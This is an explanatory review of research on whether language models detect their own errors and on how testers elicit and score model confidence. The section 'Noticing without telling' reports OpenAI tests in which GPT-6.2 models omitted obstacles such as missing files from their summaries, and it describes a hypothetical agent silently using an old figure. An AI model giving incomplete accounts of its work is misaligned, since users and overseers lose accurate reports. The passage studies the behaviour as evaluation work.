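When a model doesn't correct its own error, it may be unable to detect the error, or it may be able to detect it but still not react. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error in two positions. In one condition, the wrong answer is prefilled, meaning it is inserted at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, the wrong answer comes at the end of the user's message, and the model writes a fresh reply.

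The benchmark has three sets of errors. The first contains 286 trivial ones, such as "The answer is 3" in reply to a question about 1 + 1. The second contains 1,313 school word problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a faulty step. The third contains 448 harder mathematics solutions with errors that language models had really made. Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training and counted how often they ended up with the right answer:

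| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two rows the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

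Llama 3.1 8B, for example, solved 65.2% of the word problems when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in the model's own reply, which gives a blind spot of 97%. The average blind spot over all models and sets was 64.5%. Stronger commercial models had the gap too. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply.

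When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct most of these errors.

Tsui attributes the gap to training data. In five common datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the typical example contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two datasets that reasoning models generated, the typical example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Part of that difference must come from length, because reasoning models write far more text, but a model trained on the ordinary datasets would still get very few answers that contain a mistake and then a correction.

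To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The blind spot fell by 76%. On word problems, the model's accuracy after its own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy after the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also narrowed the gap, but most of the narrowing came from the model's improvement on its own errors. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself. This is good evidence that training data can close the gap, but weaker evidence that missing corrections caused it, in this model or in the other 13.

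Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own reply. Since most leading models now reason before they answer, the 64.5% figure applies mainly to older models and to current ones with reasoning switched off.

#### What the gap does and doesn't measure

The difference between the two conditions may not mean that models are more lenient towards their own work, because the conditions also differ in where the error appears. After writing "The answer is 3" in its own reply, a model can stop because the answer looks complete. A model that has just received a message has to write something, and working out the sum is a natural way to begin. Adding "Wait" makes stopping harder. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who seems to have written the error from the effect of whose turn it is.

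Tsui also averaged the difference in activations between the two conditions to get a pattern that marks whether the error is in the model's reply or in the user's message. Subtracting this pattern while Llama 3.1 8B processed its own error raised its accuracy on word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random pattern of the same size made no difference. At a higher strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new reply before it corrected the error, as if its own words were a message from the user. "Wait" hardly changed the activations along this pattern, so it must work in some other way.

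All the answers in the benchmark are wrong, which makes the effect of "Wait" hard to judge. In ordinary text, the word often comes just before a correction, so it hints at an error. The word may help a model tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may only make the model more likely to change any answer. Huang and colleagues had already found that models abandon right answers when someone asks them to reconsider. To distinguish between these explanations, a tester would also have to add "Wait" to right answers and count how many the model changes to wrong ones.

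The results on natural errors are much less encouraging. Tsui took mistakes that three small Qwen and Llama models had made and moved them into the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Excluding the two hardest sources of problems from one of the two collections raised the rate to between 10% and 13%, so difficulty explains part of the low figure. Tsui treats these rates as a minimum for the share of its own errors that a model knows enough to catch. For about nine in ten natural errors, attributing the mistake to the user made no difference, and whatever caused the original mistake usually caused the model to fail again.

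### Detection rates without false alarms

A study of three older models suggests that some detect their own errors far better than others. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave each model 500 of the more complex problems from GSM8K, collected its wrong solutions and asked it whether each one was correct.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | DeepSeek-Chat | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 168 | 30 | 148 |
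| Recognised as wrong | 81.5% | 56.7% | 10.1% |
| Corrected when asked to check | 26.8% | 16.7% | 29.1% |

Li concludes that the ability to detect errors varies greatly between models, from 10% to 82%. But Li asked only about wrong solutions, so these figures are hit rates, and the study has no false-alarm rates. GPT-3.5 may be good at detecting its errors, or it may call most solutions wrong whether or not they are.

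The missing false-alarm rates could remove the difference. Suppose Haiku wrongly rejected 1% of its correct solutions and GPT-3.5 wrongly rejected 44% of its own. Both would have a d′ of about 1.05, so they would be equally good at detecting errors but have very different thresholds. GPT-3.5 had 332 correct solutions, so it would have raised about 146 false alarms alongside its 137 hits. These rates are invented, but Li's results don't rule them out.

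Li's results show that a model can correct a wrong solution without explicitly judging it to be wrong. Haiku called only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions incorrect, but it corrected 43 of the 148 when Li asked it to check each step and fix any errors. The simplest explanation is that it solved those problems again and got a different answer.

Two of Li's other conclusions are less secure. Li concludes that the strongest model, DeepSeek-Chat, corrects the smallest share of its errors, but it corrected 5 out of 30, and the 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35% includes the other two models' rates. Li also concludes that telling a model where the error is makes correction harder. This was true of GPT-3.5 and Haiku, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from 5 to 8 with hints. The models also wrote the hints themselves, so many may have pointed to the wrong step.

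A better test would mix a model's right and wrong answers and ask it, in the same words each time, whether the answer is correct. Even then, wrong answers would come mostly from hard problems, so a model could do well by rejecting answers to problems that look hard. Testers can remove this cue by sampling several answers to the same problem and comparing the model's verdicts on the right and wrong ones.

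### Words the model did not choose

A model can find a wrong sum without any self-knowledge, but whether it meant to write a particular word is a fact about the model itself. Asked to name a food, one model might nearly always pick sushi and another mango, and both answers would look normal to a reader. Experimenters can put a word into a model's reply and ask whether the model recognises it as foreign. This is closer to a test of self-knowledge than proofreading is, provided the word wouldn't look out of place to other readers.

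#### Swapping a word as the model writes

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) uses inserted words that do look out of place. Cetoli had 19 open models answer 100 simple factual questions. Each time a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. The replacements were 100 such words and the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share. Nobody told the models about the swaps or asked them to look for anything, so the test measures unprompted reactions. Three of the 19 models then judged all the replies by majority vote.

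Between 1% and 46% of replies, depending on the model, included a remark that a word was out of place. Between 62% and 97% became incoherent, repetitive or overly focused on the odd word. Fewer than 0.1% of replies across all models included a statement that one word had replaced another.

Models that did comment on the odd word usually explained it wrongly. After "rowboat" appeared in an answer about the days of the week, one model wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!" and apologised. Another attributed the word to a typo in the user's question. A third wrote that it had been trying to be playful. These explanations resemble those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who confabulated reasons for their choices.

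The 0.1% figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. The program kept replacing "the" while the model was trying to explain the change, so one model wrote "Lantern is replaced with lantern". The models also had no hint that anyone could alter their words, so they had good reason to suspect a typo. How often they remark on an odd word is the fairer measure of noticing, but this doesn't require introspection, since any reader would notice "scarf" in an answer about the capital of Australia.

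Cetoli also measured surprisal, the negative of the log-probability, for the eight tokens after each swap. It was higher than in an unaltered answer for all 19 models. Cetoli concludes that every model registered the change internally, although few mentioned it. But a rise in surprisal only means that the next words became harder to predict, as they would after a strange word in anyone's text. The size of the rise was also only weakly related to how often a model mentioned the odd word. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise and mentioned the word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B's rise was less than half as large and it mentioned the word in 46%.

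#### Changing what the model had intended

If two trials use identical text, the text can't explain a difference between them. Lindsey used this in an experiment where he showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

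That answer alone proves little, because "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about something else. Lindsey therefore repeated the trial with concept injection, the technique he used to test whether models notice an unexpected thought. He added the activation pattern for "bread" before the prefilled word. The visible conversation stayed the same, but the model now tended to accept the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it.

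Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words and ran several checks:

- He compared the matching concept with random concepts, in case any disturbance made the model more agreeable.
- He injected the concept later, during the question about whether the word was an accident. This did not have a similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the word appeared.
- He asked the model to repeat the original sentence, to make sure the injection hadn't simply overwritten it.

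Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other models showed a smaller one. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly past the middle layer. Injecting about two-thirds of the way through, at the layer that had worked best for noticing an unexpected thought, had no effect here. Lindsey infers that models have several narrow mechanisms for inspecting themselves rather than one general ability.

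He proposes that the model compares the word in its reply with its own earlier prediction of what it would say. If so, its answer depends on a record of its previous state, and someone with only the transcript couldn't make the same comparison. But the injection may instead have changed what the sentence seemed to be about, so that "bread" became a reasonable response to it. The model could then have worked out again what it would have said and reached "bread" without using a record of what it had intended. The model's ability to repeat the sentence doesn't rule this out, because a model can copy a sentence correctly and still connect it with bread.

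#### Stored intentions

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a record directly in Llama 3.1 70B. Given an open request, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, the model tended to choose the same topic each time. They took this as a sign that it commits to a topic before it writes the first word. The base model, which lacks the later training that turns it into an assistant, varied its choices much more.

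They then prefilled some replies with the start of an answer on another topic, such as "Haggis is". The model had to complete its answer and report whether someone else had written the beginning. As a model reads, it stores numbers for each token and uses them when it writes later tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the numbers stored for the user's request with those from a different request, such as one to describe haggis, without changing the words of the conversation.

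This changed the model's report in both directions. In five areas where the model reliably recognised a prefilled opening, it had given "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In the opposite test, the model had chosen its topic freely, but once the stored numbers pointed to a different topic, it wrongly reported a prefill in all eight areas, although the timing of the swap mattered in some. The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer and was about to give its verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report the result.

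The model had also shown signs of recognising its own writing without being asked. It was more certain of the next word when reading its own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same prompts. The same was true of the other four models that Asvin G. and Lindsey compared with it. They traced part of this effect to an internal signal of how surprising each incoming word is, but that signal did not drive the verdict about prefilling. Applying only the part of the swap along the directions for surprise and uncertainty left the verdict unchanged, while applying the rest had the same effect as the whole swap. The mechanism that changes a model's predictions when it reads words it didn't write can therefore differ from the one behind its report. If the same is true of Cetoli's models, that would help explain why higher surprisal didn't go with more remarks.

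Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored numbers as the model's intention, but those numbers also represent the request itself. After the swap, the model may in effect have had a request to describe haggis followed by an answer about some other food. It could have detected that mismatch by comparing the two, without any record of what it had intended to say. A cleaner experiment would change the intended topic without changing the representation of the request. The evidence is also limited to one model and eight pairs of prompts.

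#### Surface cues that remain

The injection and swapping experiments show that a model's report can depend on its internal state while the text stays fixed. They don't show how useful that dependence is in ordinary conversations, where the text usually contains clues as well. For example, "bread" doesn't fit the sentence, and haggis is an unusual choice of food. A prefilled passage may also differ in style from the rest of the reply, so an outside model that read only the transcript might spot many of these insertions.

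A comparison with another model's reasoning therefore matters in these tests. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models detected changes only modestly well, and did no better on their own reasoning than on another model's.

### Noticing without telling

A model can also react to a problem without telling the user about it. Silver and colleagues saw some models recover from an altered step without mentioning it. This does little harm in a mathematics problem, because the final answer is right. It matters more when a model carries out a long task by itself, as an agent, and the user reads only its final summary.

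Suppose an agent has to add up sales from three regional files, and one is missing. It uses last quarter's figure for that region and delivers a total. The total may be close, but the user needs to know that one region's figure is from last quarter.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

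OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". An omission alone can't establish that the model noticed the obstacle and chose not to report it, as the word "deception" suggests. The model may have lost track of the missing file over a long task. The effect of the instructions fits both explanations, since they could prompt the model to report what it had already noticed or to review its work for problems.

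The record of the agent's actions can help show whether it failed to detect the missing file or detected it and failed to report it. If the agent tried to open the file, received an error and then used last quarter's figure instead, it detected the problem but didn't report it. If it never tried to open the file, it may not have detected that anything was missing. As with documents, the tester also needs control runs in which all three files are present.

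## Asking for confidence and scoring the answers

When a model labels its answer only as right or wrong, the user can't tell how close the decision was. Someone with time to recheck only ten of a hundred tables needs to know which ten are most doubtful. Testers therefore ask the model for a degree of confidence, or measure one without asking. Small differences in how they do this can change the result, so a confidence score means little unless the reader knows how it was obtained.

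### Before or after the answer

A tester can ask a model "How likely are you to add up this table correctly?" before it answers, or "How likely is 675 to be right?" afterwards. *CALIBER* (2026) treats these probabilities as different quantities. A model that hasn't answered yet can only estimate its chance of solving the problem, but once it has answered, it can judge that particular answer.

Suppose a model totals a certain table correctly in six attempts out of ten. Before each attempt, the most accurate confidence it can give is 60%. After each attempt, a good judge would give high confidence to the six right totals and low confidence to the four wrong ones. Confidence given before the answer can show which tables are hard, but not which attempts at the same table failed.

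Confidence reported before answering is still useful, because a system can use it to decide whether to look something up or pass the question to a stronger model before writing an answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared confidence before and after answering in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open models. Confidence after the answer was usually more accurate, especially in mathematics, but most of the gains were modest. It cost about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much, mainly because the model had to write the answer first, which a user who wants the answer would pay for anyway.

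If the tester asks for confidence in a separate request, the model rereads its answer as part of the conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put identical answers either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. Across six open models, putting an answer in the model's own turn raised average confidence by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked the model to rate it. They tested all four options of each multiple-choice question, including many the model wouldn't have chosen.

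### A number, a phrase or a verdict

A percentage is the easiest reply to score. Phrases such as "likely" sound more natural, but the tester has to convert them into numbers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gives the model ten phrases and the range each one covers, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also uses ten phrases and scores each at the middle of its range, so the top phrase counts as 95%. A model that is always right and always "almost certain" therefore appears slightly underconfident.

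In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) converted ChatGPT's confidence phrases, such as "likely", into probabilities in two ways. One used a survey of what 123 people took the phrases to mean. The other used ChatGPT's accuracy on separate questions where it had given the same phrase. On science exam questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 17 percentage points using the survey and 6 using ChatGPT's measured accuracy, so much of the apparent miscalibration came from the conversion.

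A yes/no question can also give a graded score. The tester asks whether the answer is true and reads the probability the model assigns to the word "True". This method, called P(True), requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Log-probability and agreement between samples

A tester can also use the probability of the answer itself. Since an answer usually has several tokens, the common method, set out in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), is to average their log-probabilities and convert the result back into a probability:

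confidence = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ) ÷ m]

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.71. Their product is 0.36, and it would keep shrinking as the answer got longer. The average depends on wording as well as on facts. If a model splits its probability between "UK" and "United Kingdom", its answer will get a low score even though both name the same country.

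The score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models to four sets of questions and measured the probability of each answer after different prompts. Right answers scored higher than wrong ones about 57% of the time after the bare question, and 76% of the time after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The figure for the models' stated confidence was 70%, better than token probability after the bare question but worse than token probability after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Kim and Kang recommend measuring the probability under the prompt that the system will use.

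A third method is to sample several answers and count how many agree. If seven out of ten give 675, confidence in 675 is 0.7. This measures output consistency, which is how often the model gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the model misreads 340 as 240 every time and gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, confidence in that answer is 1.0.

Measuring agreement between sampled answers doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but every sample costs money. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that asking for a confidence number with the answer cost 1.7 times as much as asking for the answer alone. Sampling four answers without numbers cost 4 times as much as sampling one, and asking for a number with each of the four raised this to 6.8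 times.

It isn't clear that the extra samples are worth the extra computation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three methods on 50 graduate-level science questions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement correlated best with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence worked best for choosing which answers to keep. With only 50 questions, chance could explain all of these differences.

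### With or without written reasoning

Written reasoning makes the probability of the final answer harder to interpret. Once a model has written "120 + 340 + 215 = 675", it will repeat 675 with a probability close to 1, even if it gave an earlier step a low probability. Measuring agreement between samples avoids this problem, as long as the model generates new reasoning for each one.

A model's stated confidence can take its reasoning into account, including false starts and expressions of doubt. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* lets reasoning models see their earlier reasoning when it asks for their confidence. This is sensible if the aim is an accurate figure, but it makes the figure weaker evidence of introspection, because another reader could pick up the same signs of doubt.

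Reasoning first doesn't reliably make a model's stated confidence more accurate. Tian and colleagues found no benefit for the chat models of 2023. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested models as detectors of unsafe requests and invented facts, with the threshold set so that they wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless cases. Using stated confidence, the models caught 15.5% of the real cases when they reasoned first and 10% when they didn't. Scores from token probabilities did better, probably because models state too few distinct confidence values to set such a strict threshold.

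### Three scores for the same answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of the answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 20 right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, often ten bands of equal width, and weights each group's gap by its share of the answers. In the first group, stated confidence was 90% and accuracy was 75%, a gap of 0.15. In the second, stated confidence was 60% and accuracy was 50%, a gap of 0.10.

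ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13

The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

Brier = [45 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6²] ÷ 100 = 0.230

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The 65 right and 35 wrong answers form 2,275 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 900 pairs, and 1,075 pairs are tied.

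AUROC = (900 + 537.5) ÷ 2,275 ≈ 0.63

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

Suppose the model gives the same answers but always reports 65% confidence, which matches its overall accuracy. Or suppose the tester corrects the original figures by replacing 90% with 75% and 60% with 50%.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
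|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.13 | 0.230 | 0.63 |
| Always 65% | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 75% or 50% | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.63 |

The model that always says 65% is perfectly calibrated and has a slightly better Brier score than the original, but its confidence contains no information about which answers are wrong. The original model's confidence figures do help to find errors, and recalibrating those figures removes the miscalibration without changing how the answers are ranked. Recalibration can't help the constant model find errors, because that model gives every answer the same confidence.

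The same thing happens with real data. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B sort texts into categories and compared several methods of estimating confidence against random numbers. The figures are averages over four datasets.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0 |
| Probability of the chosen label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
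| Stated confidence in each of two guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Agreement between four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |

Random numbers had a lower ECE than every method except the one with two guesses. The model was overconfident, and random numbers are presumably lower on average than the confidence it usually reported. Anyone choosing a method by ECE alone would have preferred random numbers to asking the model for its confidence.

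### Why the Brier score rewards honest confidence

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it really believes. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

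The second term doesn't depend on q. The first is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so any other q makes the expected score worse. If p is 0.7, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 90% gives 0.25.

Squaring the error is essential. If the tester used the plain difference between confidence and outcome, then for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, saying 70% would give an expected error of 0.42 and saying 100% would give 0.30. The best strategy would be to claim certainty about anything more likely than not.

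The Brier score also combines calibration with discrimination, which explains how the constant model beat the original. With the answers grouped by confidence, the score splits into three parts:

Brier = miscalibration − separation + base uncertainty

Miscalibration, the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, is 0.0175 for the original model. Separation, the weighted average of the squared gaps between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, is 0.015. Base uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Miscalibration worsened the original model's score slightly more than separation improved it.

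### Comparing models of different accuracy

Suppose two models always report 90% confidence, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30, and their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.33. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that such differences reflect accuracy, since the two models express confidence identically. Across 40 pairwise comparisons, the more accurate model tended to have the lower ECE (a correlation of −0.67).

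One proposed method compares models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which typically keeps about 78% of the questions. Another reweights the stronger model's answers until its accuracy matches the weaker model's. Under such controls, the model that had looked better calibrated was often the worse calibrated of the two.

The reweighting can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. If we reweight the first model's answers to match the second's accuracy, the first model's ECE becomes 0.20, even though its users could rely on the confidence it reports. The uncorrected score is the relevant one for those users. The controlled comparisons are more useful for testing whether a stronger model is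 less confident when it is wrong.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

AUROC also depends on how good a model is at the task. In a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, d′ measures how well the model separates the two kinds of review. The further the evidence is from the threshold between the two answers, the more confident an answer it supports.

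An ideal observer bases its confidence on all of the evidence behind its answer. If its threshold is midway between the two bell curves, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and 0.80 when d′ is 2. It uses its evidence perfectly in both cases, so the second score is higher only because the evidence is better.

Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the tester actually saw. Dividing it by the real d′ gives the M-ratio:

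M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

If d′ is 2 and the confidence ratings look like those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, which means some of the information behind the answers didn't reach the confidence ratings. A ratio above 1 means the confidence ratings contain more information than the answers used, for example because the model rechecked its work.

The ideal observer's confidence is entirely first-order, so even a perfect M-ratio of 1 is no sign of a separate monitoring process.

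Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, argue that testers should use meta-d′ wherever the task allows it. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three two-choice tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC had a correlation of 0.9 with d′, as the theory predicts. The two measures disagreed when comparing DeepSeek on the first task with Mistral on the second, since DeepSeek had the higher AUROC but Mistral had the higher M-ratio.

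Each of these estimates took 10,000 to 20,000 trials. Servajean and Servajean also acknowledge recent evidence that the M-ratio isn't completely independent of task performance or of a general tendency towards high confidence.

### When the M-ratio doesn't apply

Most questions people ask a language model don't have two fixed answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four small open models on trivia questions, using the average log-probability of each answer as the measure of confidence. The first version reported M-ratios, but a later version withdrew them because the calculation couldn't measure what it was meant to.

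When a model classifies a film review, d′ comes from its choice between "positive" and "negative", and meta-d′ comes from its confidence in that choice. An open question has no such choice, so a tester can calculate d′ by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of case and confidence as the evidence. But then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness. If the bell curves for right and wrong answers have equal widths, the M-ratio is 1 by construction, however informative the confidence is.

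The published M-ratios differed between models only because the widths weren't equal. Cacioli found that ranking the models by M-ratio gave almost the same order as ranking them by the ratio of those widths (a rank correlation of 0.95).

The replacement measure needs no assumption about bell curves. It is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

information in confidence about correctness ÷ total uncertainty about correctness

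In the example with 100 answers, uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen answer is right is 0.934 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Knowing the model's confidence reduces it to 0.887 bits, so confidence removes about 5% of the uncertainty. For the model that always reports 65%, confidence removes none. Small samples inflate this measure, so Cacioli shuffles the confidence values many times and subtracts the average result.

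Changing the measure reversed the study's comparison between models, but confidence was still more informative in some subjects than in others. Another paper by Cacioli, *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), cites M-ratio results for four models on open trivia questions as background for training a model on its weakest subject.

Cacioli and the Servajeans largely agree about which tasks suit meta-d′. The Servajeans note that testers can relabel open answers as right or wrong, but warn that this may violate the measure's assumptions. For two-choice tasks, meta-d′ remains useful for comparing models or tasks with different d′.

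### How the scale changes the result

When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, models use very few of the 101 possible values. Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions in *Beyond 0–100* (first titled "Rescaling confidence"). Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 in 68% of cases.

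Dai and Wang then changed the scale. When they told the models that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, the replies still clustered near the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 values are multiples of five, but those values made up 58% to 68% of replies. Some models often gave numbers outside that scale. The numbers reflect writing habits in addition to any estimate of being right.

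A scale from 0 to 20 did better than the standard one for all seven models in that comparison, the original six and an older Llama model. GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05, its meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92, and its M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95. But Dai and Wang's M-ratios have the same problem as Cacioli's. Their formulas calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same confidence ratings, at different thresholds, and none of the three tests is a simple two-choice task. The value they report as meta-d′ still measures how well high confidence separates right from wrong answers at one threshold. A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but a tester should compare the two scales by AUROC before relying on the improvement.

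Merdjanovska and colleagues get finer values from the usual scale by averaging over the digits a model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a model that writes "95" may have given the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8. If the second digit is certain, the average is about 93. Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on a set of film reviews, and averaging increased that to 630.

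The extra values made it easier to set a threshold. To reach 98% accuracy on the reviews it kept, a system had to set aside 39.7% of the total with the original numbers and 28.1% with the averaged ones. AUROC, averaged over all four datasets, rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the main benefit was a wider choice of thresholds.

### Faults to check for

- Collapsed confidence values: Count how many different values the model used and how often it used the commonest one. With few values, results can depend on the scoring software. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of answers rejected and measured the area under the curve. Agreement between samples ranked first of five methods when they joined the points with straight lines and last when they used steps, which match the thresholds that really exist. ECE is also sensitive to grouping. For GPT-5.2 on general knowledge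 questions, Dai and Wang got 0.082 with bands of equal width and 0.051 with groups of equal size.

- Too few wrong answers: AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so its precision depends on the smaller group. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right and its AUROC is 0.75, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.93. With 1,000 questions and 50 errors, it narrows to about 0.69 to 0.81. A very hard test has the opposite problem, because there are too few right answers.

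- Pooling easy and hard questions: Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and always says 90%, then gets 30 of 100 hard ones right and always says 30%. Within each set, its AUROC is 0.5. For the two sets together, it is 0.81 and the ECE is zero. The model has only recognised which questions are hard, and the topic may have been enough for that. Testers should report each set separately, or compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

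- Grading errors: People should check a sample of the automatic grades for every model. In Cacioli (2026), *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, such a check showed that the grader had missed 30% of right answers. Cacioli argued that this wouldn't affect the order of the results, since a model gives the same long-winded answers at every temperature. That argument doesn't cover comparisons between models. A later check for *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which used the same grader, found that it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After a correction, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four models to the third.

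## How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, by an amount that depends on the model and the task. Most still give somewhat higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones, so the figures can help someone choose which answers to recheck, even though answers given 90% confidence may be right less than 90% of the time.

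### From token probabilities to stated numbers

An early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The probability that the largest models assigned to a letter closely matched how often that letter was right. Calibration improved with model size and with example questions in the prompt, and got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

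These were token probabilities, mostly from models without training as assistants. Training with human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, tends to distort them. Suppose a model gives 675 a 70% chance of being the right total. If training rewards right answers, the best strategy is to write 675 every time. The probability of writing 675 then rises towards 1 and no longer reflects the model's uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this by using a single temperature setting to spread the probabilities out again.

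Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their own probabilities, which the researchers estimated by sampling ten answers. On trivia questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for sampled probabilities. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 0.350 and 0.445. Asking ChatGPT for four guesses, each with a probability, reduced its ECE on science questions from 0.234 to 0.065. But Claude 1's stated confidence was less well calibrated than its sampled probabilities on two of the three question sets.

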